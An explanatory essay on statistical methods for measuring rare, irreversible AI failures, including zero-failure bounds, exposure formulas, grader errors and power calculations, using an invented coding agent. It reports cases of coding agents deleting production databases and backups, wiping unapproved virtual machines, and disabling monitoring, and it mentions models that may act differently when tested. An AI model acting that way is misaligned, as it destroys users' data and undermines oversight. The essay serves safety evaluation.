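# Measuring rare and irreversible AI failures with surrogate endpoints and tail estimation

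## What has to be measured when a failure is too rare or too harmful to observe?

Before releasing a language model (a program that responds to inputs with text and, increasingly, commands to other software), a developer usually runs it on a prepared set of inputs and counts how often the result is harmful. Counting works well for errors that occur once in ten or a hundred attempts, but badly for some of the errors developers fear most. Certain failures are so rare that a test of ordinary size will contain none of them. Others do irreversible damage, so the developer cannot let them happen in order to count them. The developer still has to judge whether a safety measure makes such failures less likely. Statisticians and medical researchers faced both problems long before AI developers did, and most of the methods now in use come from their work.

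Coding agents, for example, can destroy data because they are language models that use a programmer's tools to read files, run commands and change live systems. In the system card (safety report) for its GPT-5.3-Codex model, OpenAI warned that a request as plain as "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. Fortune (2025) reported in July that an agent made by the company Replit had deleted a live company database with data on more than 1,200 executives. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the system.

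Suppose a company runs a coding agent that irreversibly deletes production data, the live data its customers depend on, in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. The company gives a second version extra safety training, hoping to halve the rate to 1 in 20,000. The figures are invented, but real developers also have to determine whether such training worked.

The safety training here is the *intervention*, a change whose purpose is to make the system safer; a filter on the agent's commands or a second program that watches it would be interventions too. A trial that compares the old version with the new one has two *arms*. The *target endpoint* is the real failure the company wants to prevent, in this case the permanent loss of a customer's data. A *surrogate endpoint* is a more easily observed outcome that the company measures in its place, such as an attempted deletion on a dummy server. (The term comes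 from clinical trials, where a drug's effect on blood pressure may stand in for its effect on strokes.)

A *rollout* is one complete run of the model on one input. For the coding agent, that is one task from the first instruction to the end. The *failure rate* is the probability that a rollout, on an input drawn from a stated distribution, ends in the failure. The unit matters because published rates do not all use the same one. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts 8.6 violations of the company's harassment policy per 100,000 conversation turns, whereas one rollout of a long coding task may contain dozens of turns.

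A *grader*, which can be a person, a program or another model, must also decide whether a rollout counts as a failure. This can be difficult. In one case from the GPT-5.6 card, a user had approved deleting three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it picked three others and ran its destructive cleanup on those. A grader that saw only the delete commands, without the names the user had approved, would have had no reason to mark the rollout as a failure.

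When failures are rare, a grader's false alarms can outnumber them and hide a real improvement. Suppose the company's grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless rollouts, which would be respectable accuracy for most purposes. In 100,000 tasks, the old agent causes about 10 real deletions and the grader adds about 100 false alarms. The new agent causes 5 deletions, with about the same number of false alarms. Total flags fall only from 110 to 105, so the intervention appears to have almost no effect even though it halved the failure rate.

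Even with a perfect grader, a count from a sample is uncertain, and a *confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty as a range. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true rate 95% of the time if the whole test were repeated many times. If the company runs 100,000 tasks with the old agent and counts 10 deletions, the interval is about 4.8 to 18.4 deletions per 100,000. This range just includes 5 per 100,000, the rate the company hopes the new version will achieve, so the company cannot confidently rule out that the old agent's true rate is only half the observed rate.

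### How exposure turns a small rate into a likely event

What a failure rate means in practice depends on *exposure*, the number of rollouts that will take place in deployment. If each rollout fails with probability p, it passes without failure with probability 1 − p, and N independent rollouts all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at one in a million and N at one million, the probability of at least one failure is about 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures for a single day of queries and rounds the answer to 1. But 1 is the expected number of failures, N times p, which approximates the probability well only when it is far below 1. A service with these figures would have no failures on more than a third of days and two or more on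 about a quarter.

For the two versions of the coding agent the formula gives the following.

| Tasks in deployment | Old agent: expected deletions | Old agent: chance of at least one | New agent: expected deletions | New agent: chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 5 | 99.3% |

Over 100,000 tasks, both versions will almost certainly destroy somebody's data, so the training's only benefit is to reduce the expected number of losses from ten to five. That matters if each loss is bad but bearable. It helps little with events that are "catastrophic" in the sense that the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses the word, meaning behaviour that must never occur in the real world. To make even one such event unlikely, a developer would need a failure rate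 far below one divided by the number of tasks.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. This gap matters even if testing and deployment are otherwise the same. The Alignment Research Center points out that an AI system typically spends more time in deployment than in training, so a constant failure rate can be low enough to stay hidden during training but high enough to make a failure likely at some point in deployment.

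The formula assumes that rollouts fail independently. That is doubtful when one customer sends the same faulty task a thousand times, or when a bad software update reaches every user in one afternoon, because failures then come in clusters. For the same average failure rate, clustering raises the chance of seeing no failures above what the formula gives, and makes the damage worse when failures do occur.

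### Rarity and irreversibility

Rarity and irreversibility often occur together, but they are separate obstacles to measurement. An agent that emails the wrong customer cannot take the message back, yet its developer might see that mistake every day. A server crash that happens once in a million runs can be fixed with a restart.

Rarity is a problem of sample size. If a failure occurs in 1 in 10,000 rollouts, a developer that can afford ten million harmless rollouts would count about a thousand failures and could estimate the rate quite precisely. A developer that can afford only ten thousand has a 37% chance of seeing no failures, though it could still calculate an upper bound on the rate from that result. Better estimation methods can help it learn more from a limited sample, because it can safely observe failures and is limited only by the cost of running more rollouts.

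Irreversibility does rule out direct measurement. To measure the old agent's deletions in live use, the company would have to let about ten customers lose their data to get the interval given above. A more efficient statistical method would not make that acceptable, so the company has to observe some other event that does no lasting harm.

Whether a loss is irreversible also depends on more than the model. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, and its backups in a single call to the cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* adds that the company recovered its data two days later. A television production apparently did lose months of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes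 TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The agents may have behaved equally recklessly, with the outcome depending on whether a copy survived somewhere. Attempted deletions therefore include some that cause no permanent loss, so a developer that counts attempts is already using a surrogate for the endpoint it wants to measure.

Evaluators usually count attempts in a simulated environment, where the agent issues real commands and other software simulates the results. OpenAI starts with its own staff's past coding tasks, keeps each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and has the new model generate that turn afresh. Replaying a command that changes an outside system would change that system again. According to the GPT-5.6 card, a second model therefore simulates the tools, with access to a copy of the codebase, a database of earlier calls and responses, and read-only connections to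 outside systems.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 tasks. The grader, a monitoring model, flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 times for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). These are about the closest published data to the invented example, since they compare two versions on matched tasks and the rate roughly halves. However, neither figure is a deletion rate, because the flagged category includes disabling monitoring systems and uploading sensitive files as well as deleting cloud data without approval. The two models also differ in far more than one intervention, since OpenAI changed their training from the earliest data onwards.

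A simulation makes the deletion harmless but no less rare. If the agent attempts a deletion in 1 task out of 10,000, the company still needs a great many simulated tasks to compare its two arms. The company also can't be sure that the agent behaves in the simulation as it would outside, and this is doubtful if the model can detect that it is being tested.

### Two sources of chance

Two different agents can have the same failure rate of 1 in 10,000 over a large number of varied tasks. The first has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing on every task. The second handles 9,999 kinds of task perfectly but wipes the database every time it meets the remaining kind, such as a task involving a folder with an unusual name.

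Chance affects both which input arrives and which output the model produces for it. The output varies because a language model normally picks each next piece of text at random from a set of weighted options. A query's *elicitation probability*, a term from Jones and colleagues, is the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it produces the failure. If p(x) is the elicitation probability of input x, and inputs come from a distribution D, the failure rate is the average of p(x) over D. The first agent has p(x) = 0.0001 for every input, while the second has p(x) = 1 for a tiny fraction of inputs and 0 for the rest.

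The two agents need different tests. If the company runs 1,000 tasks a hundred times each, it should see about ten failures from the first agent. It will probably see none from the second, because there is only about a 10% chance that the 1,000 tasks include the fatal kind. To test the second agent, the company would do better to use a new task for every run.

Real models mix the two patterns, and tests that sample one answer per input can miss many failures. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. For each request, they took one "greedy" answer, in which the model always chooses the likeliest next piece of text, and then drew 10,000 random answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the requests, but for 74% of them at least one of the 10,000 random answers was harmful. Qwen2.5-7B had the same greedy rate, but its figure for the random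 answers was 64%. Comparing two arms on one answer per request can therefore miss a difference that appears with repeated sampling.

Published estimates therefore do not all refer to the same quantity. The Alignment Research Center treats the model as a fixed function that gives one action per input, so only the input is random. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful output for a fixed query. Jones and colleagues account for randomness in both the queries and the outputs. They compute the probability of at least one failure across n queries as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁, …, pₙ are the queries' elicitation probabilities. This is the exposure formula with a separate probability for each query.

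### Every rate belongs to a distribution of inputs

Because the failure rate is an average over inputs, it changes when the inputs change, even if the model stays the same. For example, users of GPT-5.6 reported file deletions in July 2026. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, as saying that these usually happened when the user had given the agent full access to the machine, without a sandbox (a sealed-off workspace) or an automatic review of commands. The agent then tried to redefine the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, and deleted the folder by mistake.

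Suppose that the invented agent's deletions all come from users who work this way, and that these users send 1% of tasks. If the deletion rate on their tasks is 1 in 100, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. If the group grows to 2% of tasks, the overall rate doubles to 1 in 5,000. A safety-trained version that halves the rate within the group would bring the overall rate back to 1 in 10,000, and the company might conclude that the training had no effect. Comparing both versions on the same tasks avoids this mistake, but the company still wouldn't know what mix of tasks to expect in the future.

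Much smaller changes can also matter. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguard, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of answering harmfully was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of 25 paraphrases. A test set with only the original wording would have made the risk look close to zero.

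Developers often choose test inputs for their difficulty, which pushes measured rates up, or for convenience, which can push them either way. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most pre-release evaluations give limited evidence about how often a failure will occur in use, because they cover too little and their inputs are unrepresentative. They propose replaying real conversations, which brings the distribution of test inputs closer to that in deployment. However, OpenAI cautions that its simulation of staff coding tasks does not directly measure safety among outside customers, whose tasks differ.

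In the hardest case, testers cannot produce the dangerous input. The Alignment Research Center imagines a system that waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle before it acts harmfully. Even a perfectly accurate failure rate would miss this danger if it were measured on an input distribution that excludes the solution.

A developer that cannot count failures directly can use two methods. *Tail estimation* keeps the target endpoint, or a simulated version of it, and infers its small probability from indirect samples. The *tail* is the extreme end of a distribution, here the rare inputs or outputs that carry most of the risk. The surrogate method measures a different, more frequent event and relies on evidence that a change in that event predicts a change in the real failure.

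## How much does a test with no failures show?

The simplest evidence about a rare failure is a test in which it never happened. Suppose the company runs its coding agent on n tasks and sees no deletions. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher, since an unsafe agent can complete all n tasks without a deletion by chance. This result still gives an upper bound on the true rate.

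As in the exposure formula, n independent rollouts all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as the failure rate p rises. The upper bound at confidence c is the rate at which a clean test would have a probability of only 1 − c:

(1 − p)^n = 1 − c, so p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n).

For ten rollouts with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Ten trials are therefore too few to tell an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses this calculation to criticise a rule that lets an agent act unattended after ten clean approvals.

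For larger tests, the bound at 95% confidence is about 3/n, a shortcut called the *rule of three*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Solving the exact formula for n shows that a bound of p at confidence c requires log(1 − c)/log(1 − p) clean rollouts, rounded up.

| Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Clean rollouts required | Rule of three |
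|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 30,000 |

A test with no failures, however long, can only support a claim that the failure rate is below some small number, never that it is zero, as Chang (2026) emphasises in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*.

The last row of the table applies to the invented coding agent, whose old version deletes data in 1 of 10,000 tasks. To show that the new version has a lower rate, the company needs 29,956 tasks without a deletion. But if training has halved the true rate to 1 in 20,000, the new version has only a 22% chance of completing them all without a deletion. For a 90% chance, its rate would have to be about 1 in 284,000. A zero-failure test therefore suits a system much safer than the bound, and comparing two arms requires other methods.

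The bound also loosens when a developer watches for many kinds of failure at once. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple bound of log(M/α)/n for M kinds of failure, where α is 1 − c. With 100 kinds of failure and none observed, the developer could say with 95% confidence that each has a rate below about 7.6/n, compared with 3/n for a single kind.

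### Why testing alone cannot certify extreme reliability

Suppose the company expects its agent to carry out a billion tasks and wants the chance of at least one deletion to stay below 1%. By the exposure formula, the failure rate must then be below about 10^−11. To show this at 95% confidence, the company needs about 3 × 10^11 clean rollouts, which is 300 times the number of tasks in deployment. At a thousand rollouts per second, the test would take nine and a half years. With the same 1% limit, the ratio stays at about 300 for smaller deployments, so a company that expects only 1,000 tasks needs about 300,000 clean rollouts.

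Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average it would run for about 10^10 hours before failing, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

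They also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other approach is to combine several programs that rarely fail and rely on them not to fail together. If three independently written versions each fail once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority, the system should fail about three times in 10^12 runs if the failures are independent. But testers would have to verify that independence. Butler and Finelli give an example in which versions fail together a thousand times more often than independence predicts, yet a century of testing would probably not reveal it. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program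 on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. A developer who multiplies the failure rate of an agent by that of its monitor also assumes independence, which is wrong if the same unusual command makes both fail.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the required testing time falls to 1.32 years. The exception might cover an AI system that a power station consults once a day, but it would not cover a coding agent with a billion tasks.

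Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that testing could not establish such low failure rates before deployment (*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, 1993). They describe one response, which is to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on such a rate. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, a safety case could not assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate had to add separate protection.

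### What prior evidence can add

The bound so far uses only the test result. A developer usually knows more, for instance that earlier versions behaved well, and Bayesian statistics can take this into account. The developer starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and then gives each rate more or less weight according to how probable the test result would be at that rate.

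Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer with no useful prior knowledge. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will run for another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has only a 50% chance of running for as long again without failing. If we count tasks instead of hours, 99% confidence that the next billion tasks will be free of failures requires 99 billion tests without a failure, which is about a third of the earlier figure and no more feasible.

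A stronger prior reduces the burden. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a cautious version of the method that asks the assessor for only one judgement: a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The assessor wants to show that the rate is below a less strict bound b. The method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits this judgement, which places the rate at ε with probability θ and at b otherwise. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the rate is below b is at least

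θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

In the paper's example, θ is 75%, ε is 1 in 100,000 and b is 1 in 10,000. The formula then gives 95% confidence after about 20,500 clean tests, compared with 29,956 for the classical method, which uses no prior. The number falls to about 8,300 if θ is 90% and rises to about 32,700 if θ is 50%. The last figure is higher than the classical one because the formula treats all remaining doubt as pessimistically as possible.

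For the billion-task target, nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the rate is at most 10^−12 and wants to show that it is below 10^−11. On the same cautious assumption, a million rollouts without a failure leave the assessor's confidence at 90%, because a system at either rate would almost certainly show no failures.

The main question is whether anyone can justify such a prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, list successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code and the quality of the development process as possible evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that a good track record contributes little. If a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, an observer who started out ignorant should give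 the next one a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give about 92%, and only if the next system is similar to the others, which is a large assumption for a retrained language model. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long period of operation without failures can establish that it did not. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities have often proved wrong.

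### Rollouts that share a cause of failure

Both the classical and the Bayesian calculations above assume independent rollouts. Suppose the company builds 3,000 test tasks from 30 prompt templates, filling in each template 100 times with different file names. If the template alone determines whether the agent deletes data, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 9.5%. If the template only partly determines the outcome, the bound lies between those two values.

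Running every test in the same environment can make a clean record even more misleading. If the dummy server lacks a permission that real servers grant, every attempted deletion may fail, and the record will be clean no matter how reckless the agent is.

Dependence also matters when a harmful outcome requires several steps. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analyse tests that divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. If an agent has a 1% chance of passing each of two milestones and the results are independent, its chance of passing both is 1 in 10,000. If one hidden condition decides both results, the chance is 1 in 100, although the pass rates in separate tests would be the same in either case.

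Even with independent attempts, how much a clean record shows depends on what happens after the agent fails an attempt. In one example, an agent fails all ten trials at each of four milestones, and the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

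If an assessor doubts that test results are independent, additional tests without a failure can lower confidence in the system. When Salako and Zhao gave their assessor some prior suspicion that results were positively correlated, confidence in the bound on the failure rate first rose with the number of failure-free tests and eventually fell. A very long run without failures could come from a reliable system, but it could also come from an unreliable one whose tests are too easy or whose grader misses failures. Confidence does not fall if the assessor assigns some probability to the software having no faults. That may be reasonable for a simple reactor shutdown program, but Salako and Zhao do not expect self-driving software that relies on machine learning to be free of faults.

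### Unrepresentative tests and repeated attempts

A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. Human supervision can also change what the test measures. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that if a reviewer catches an agent's bad actions before they take effect, the clean record reflects the agent and the reviewer together. An operator who removes the reviewer needs to know how often the agent fails alone.

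Developers can also invalidate the bound by testing until they get the result they want. Suppose the agent's true failure rate equals the bound, so a full-length test has a 5% chance of showing no failures. Each time a failure appears, the developer applies a patch that doesn't change the rate and restarts the test. Within 14 attempts, the developer has a 51% chance of getting a test with no failures.

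Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, bound a different quantity, the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Their bound remains valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. They tried it on records of real coding-agent sessions, in which a model had sorted the failures into 538 categories. Bringing the bound below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average, about a hundred times the 29 clean trials in the table, because new kinds of failure kept appearing.

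### Graders that make mistakes

The company's grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless rollouts. If the true failure rate is 0.001%, a million rollouts would contain about 10 real failures and produce about 1,000 false alarms, so about 99% of the grader's flags would be false even if it caught every real failure. An agent that never fails would have only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 rollouts without a flag. People can correct these false flags by reading every flagged rollout, or about 1,010 in a million.

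Missed failures are harder to correct because nothing draws attention to them. If the grader catches a fraction s of real failures, a test without flags bounds s × p instead of the failure rate p, so the company has to divide the usual bound by s. For 2,995 clean rollouts, the bound rises from 0.1% with a perfect grader to 0.2% if the grader catches half of all failures, and to 1% if it catches a tenth. If the grader cannot recognise a certain kind of failure at all, a clean record of any length gives no information about that kind. If s differs between two arms, the more dangerous arm can look safer.

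Estimating s is also a rare-event problem. At a failure rate of 0.001%, a grader that misses half of the failures leaves about one missed failure in 200,000 unflagged rollouts, which is too few to find by reading a sample. The company can instead plant known failures. If the grader catches 20 out of 20, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that it catches at least 86% of failures like the planted ones. But real failures may be less obvious than the ones the testers thought to plant.

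Li and colleagues have people check a random sample of the results and use those checks to correct for the grader's errors. This works only if every real failure has some chance of a human check, including failures the grader marked harmless. In their experiment, the method cut the number of human labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions from 3,045 to 8,943. That is worthwhile when sessions cost little to run and human labels cost a lot. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, had already noticed the same shift in conventional software. As faster computers made very long tests practical, the trustworthiness of the test setup and the grader increasingly limited what a clean record could establish.

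## How can two safety interventions be compared when both show few or no failures?

Suppose the company runs the old and the new coding agent on 10,000 tasks each, and neither deletes anything. If the old agent fails once in 10,000 tasks on average and the safety training halved that rate, the old agent has a 37% chance of no failures and the new one has a 61% chance, so there is a 22% chance that neither fails. That chance would be the same if the training had instead doubled the failure rate from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000, so we can't tell from this result which agent is safer.

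Two agents can have the same upper bound and very different failure rates. Each arm with no failures has an upper bound of about 3 failures in 10,000 tasks, which rules out only higher rates. The old agent could still fail in 2 of 10,000 tasks and the new one in 2 of a million, or the other way round.

Small counts above zero can also be misleading. Although the new agent's true deletion rate is half the old one's, in a test with 10,000 tasks per arm it has fewer deletions 47% of the time, the same number 35% of the time, and more 18% of the time.

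*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes a similar mistake, which it calls an "empty-tail artifact". In its experiment, tools broke at random at preset rates. At the three lowest rates, no tool broke in any of 90 test conditions, because the researchers had scheduled too few trials. On a graph, this result would look the same as an effect that really disappears when failures become rare.

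### An exact test based on the total number of failures

Once some failures have occurred, the company can compare how many fall in each arm. If both agents have the same true failure rate and run the same number of tasks, each failure is equally likely to come from either arm. Under this assumption, the company takes the total number of failures as given and calculates the *p-value*, which is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one it saw. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 5% as evidence of a real difference. The calculation does not require the true failure rate, which nobody knows.

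If all k failures come from one arm, the two-sided p-value, which counts lopsided splits in both directions, is 2 × (1/2)^k. Five failures against none give 0.063 and six against none give 0.031, so when one arm has no failures, the other needs at least six to reach the 5% threshold. The other arm needs at least eight failures if the safer arm has one, ten if it has two, and fifteen if it has five.

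The number of tasks does not matter as long as it is the same in both arms, so six failures against none is equally strong evidence of a difference whether each arm has 10,000 tasks or ten million. If the arms differ in size and the interventions are equally effective, an arm with a third of the tasks is expected to have a third of the failures.

The same method gives a range for the size of the effect. After six failures against none, the company can say with 95% confidence that the new agent's failure rate is at most 85% of the old agent's. The training may have removed nearly all deletions or only about a sixth of them. Even if the training halves the failure rate, a result this clear is unlikely, because six failures will all come from the old agent only 9% of the time.

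If neither arm has a failure, there are no failures to split between them. *Exact Inference for Random Effects Meta-Analyses for Small, Sparse Data* (Gronsbell, McCaw and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to clinical trials and concludes that a trial with no events in either arm provides no information about the ratio of the two risks.

OpenAI's comparison had 73 flagged tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for GPT-6 Astra, out of 54,218. These were enough failures for a clear answer, since the test gives a p-value of about 0.0002, which makes chance a poor explanation for the difference.

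### How many rollouts a comparison needs

A test's *power* is its probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 5% threshold with 80% power, the number of rollouts per arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, the formula gives about 470,000 rollouts per arm. The company should then see about 47 deletions from the old agent and 24 from the new one. The exact test is slightly more cautious and needs about half a million rollouts per arm. A larger effect is easier to detect: if the training cut the rate to a tenth, about 110,000 rollouts per arm would be enough.

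Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this kind of calculation to eight public test suites with 250 to 2,100 prompts. (*Red-teaming* means trying to provoke harmful behaviour to find it before release.) To detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs 4,670 prompts per arm. The eight suites have only a 15% to 59% chance of detecting it. But 299 prompts with no failures are enough to show that a single model's rate is below 1%. A suite can therefore be large enough to bound one model's failure rate and still be far too small to compare two models.

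All these figures are for independent rollouts. If a test set has 25 variants of each prompt and their results have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur calculates that each variant counts as only 0.29 of an independent prompt. The company would then need about 1.6 million rollouts per arm instead of 470,000.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compares the small open model Qwen3-8B before and after extra training to compare secret tokens safely. A plain equality test is insecure because the time it takes can reveal information about the secret. The original and retrained models each typically produced no insecure comparisons in 2,000 rollouts. It took about 350,000 rollouts in total for their confidence intervals to separate, confirming that the training had worked. The paper proposes an estimator that needs fewer rollouts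 because it extrapolates from a version of the model that fails more often.

Reichherzer and colleagues also tested the model on a program that converts configuration files and has to reject malicious ones. The model failed 5 times in 50,000 rollouts after eight training steps, and 8 times in 100,000 after nine. If both versions had the same failure rate, the later one would be expected to have eight or nine of the 13 failures, because it had two thirds of the rollouts. The 150,000 rollouts therefore didn't show which version was safer. It took only 5,824 rollouts to see that the version after six steps was less safe, because it failed 25 times, a rate more than forty times that of either later version.

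The comparison also depends on what the grader counts as a failure. In all 13 failures, the program loaded the file safely but did not handle the resulting error, so it failed the security test without doing anything unsafe.

### How much evidence a clean result provides

A clean result in one arm can still help a developer choose between two specific failure rates. Let p_u be an unacceptable rate and p_s a safer one. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result at the first rate divided by its probability at the second. For n rollouts without a failure it is

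[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

The developer multiplies the prior odds of the unacceptable rate by this ratio. A ratio of 1 favours neither rate, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more strongly the result favours the safer rate. Kaur compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% using 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If none of the prompts produces harm, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of 44%.

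The formula also gives the number of clean rollouts needed to bring the ratio down to a target τ. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)] ≤ ln τ.

The logarithm on the left is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / [p_u(1 − r)].

Here r is p_s/p_u, and the approximation uses ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Kaur sets the target τ at 1/(L × O), where releasing an unsafe model would be L times as bad as an unnecessary delay and O is the prior odds of the higher rate. For even odds and L = 100, τ is 0.01.

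| Higher rate (the safer rate is half of it) | Clean rollouts for τ = 0.1 | Clean rollouts for τ = 0.01 | Rollouts per arm for a comparison with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 915 | 4,670 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 9,204 | about 47,000 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 92,097 | about 470,000 |

A developer cannot count on a test with no failures, even when the agent rarely fails. An agent that deletes data in 1 of 20,000 tasks has only a 10% chance of completing 46,049 tasks without a deletion, and a 1% chance of completing 92,097.

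Whether a single failure counts against a model depends on the failure rates being compared. One harmful answer in 520 prompts favours a rate of 0.1% over 0.05% by about 1.5 to 1. But it favours 0.5% over 1% by almost 7 to 1, because a model with a 1% rate would probably have given about five harmful answers.

### Rankings that reverse with more samples

The ranking of two models can depend on how many answers the tester samples for each request. In Angell and colleagues' repeated-sampling experiment, Llama-3.1-8B at first gave at least one harmful answer to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) likewise found that several models that looked about equally safe with few samples per request had very different failure probabilities under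 repeated sampling.

Such a reversal can happen without any statistical error. For example, model A might give harmful answers 1% of the time on a tenth of requests and never on the rest, while model B gives them 0.01% of the time on every request. A's average failure rate is then ten times B's. After ten samples per request, A has failed at least once on about 1% of requests and B on about 0.1%. After 10,000 samples, A has failed on about 10% and B on about 63%. A developer worried about ordinary users who ask once should compare average failure rates and prefer B, while one worried about an attacker who can ask the same thing thousands of times should compare the share of requests that produce harm at least once in that many attempts and prefer A.

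### Ways to reduce the number of rollouts

The company can give both agents the same tasks and compare the results task by task. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) compares models with the exact McNemar test, which counts only the tasks on which one model succeeds and the other fails. The test then applies the same coin-toss calculation as above. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which evaluates a Yiddish language model, notes that the paired test is more powerful than an unpaired one because it controls for each item's difficulty.

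How much pairing reduces the number of tasks needed depends on why the agents fail. If certain tasks always cause a deletion, and the training fixes half of them without creating new ones, the trained agent does better on every task where the two arms differ. About 158,000 tasks per arm are then enough, a third of the earlier figure. If each deletion is an independent accident that could happen on any task, the two agents almost never fail on the same task, and pairing barely reduces the number needed.

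Two models can also be paired by using the same random numbers to choose their words. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. With a shared random seed, two models that assign the same probabilities to the next word will pick the same word. This reduces the variance of the difference in scores by twice the covariance between the two models' scores. On ordinary benchmarks, it cut the number of samples needed by up to 75%. The researchers expect the method to work best for similar models, such as two versions of the same base model, which are usually what a test of a safety intervention compares. But their benchmarks did not measure rare failures, and in a long coding session, one different word early on can lead the two agents to act differently from then on.

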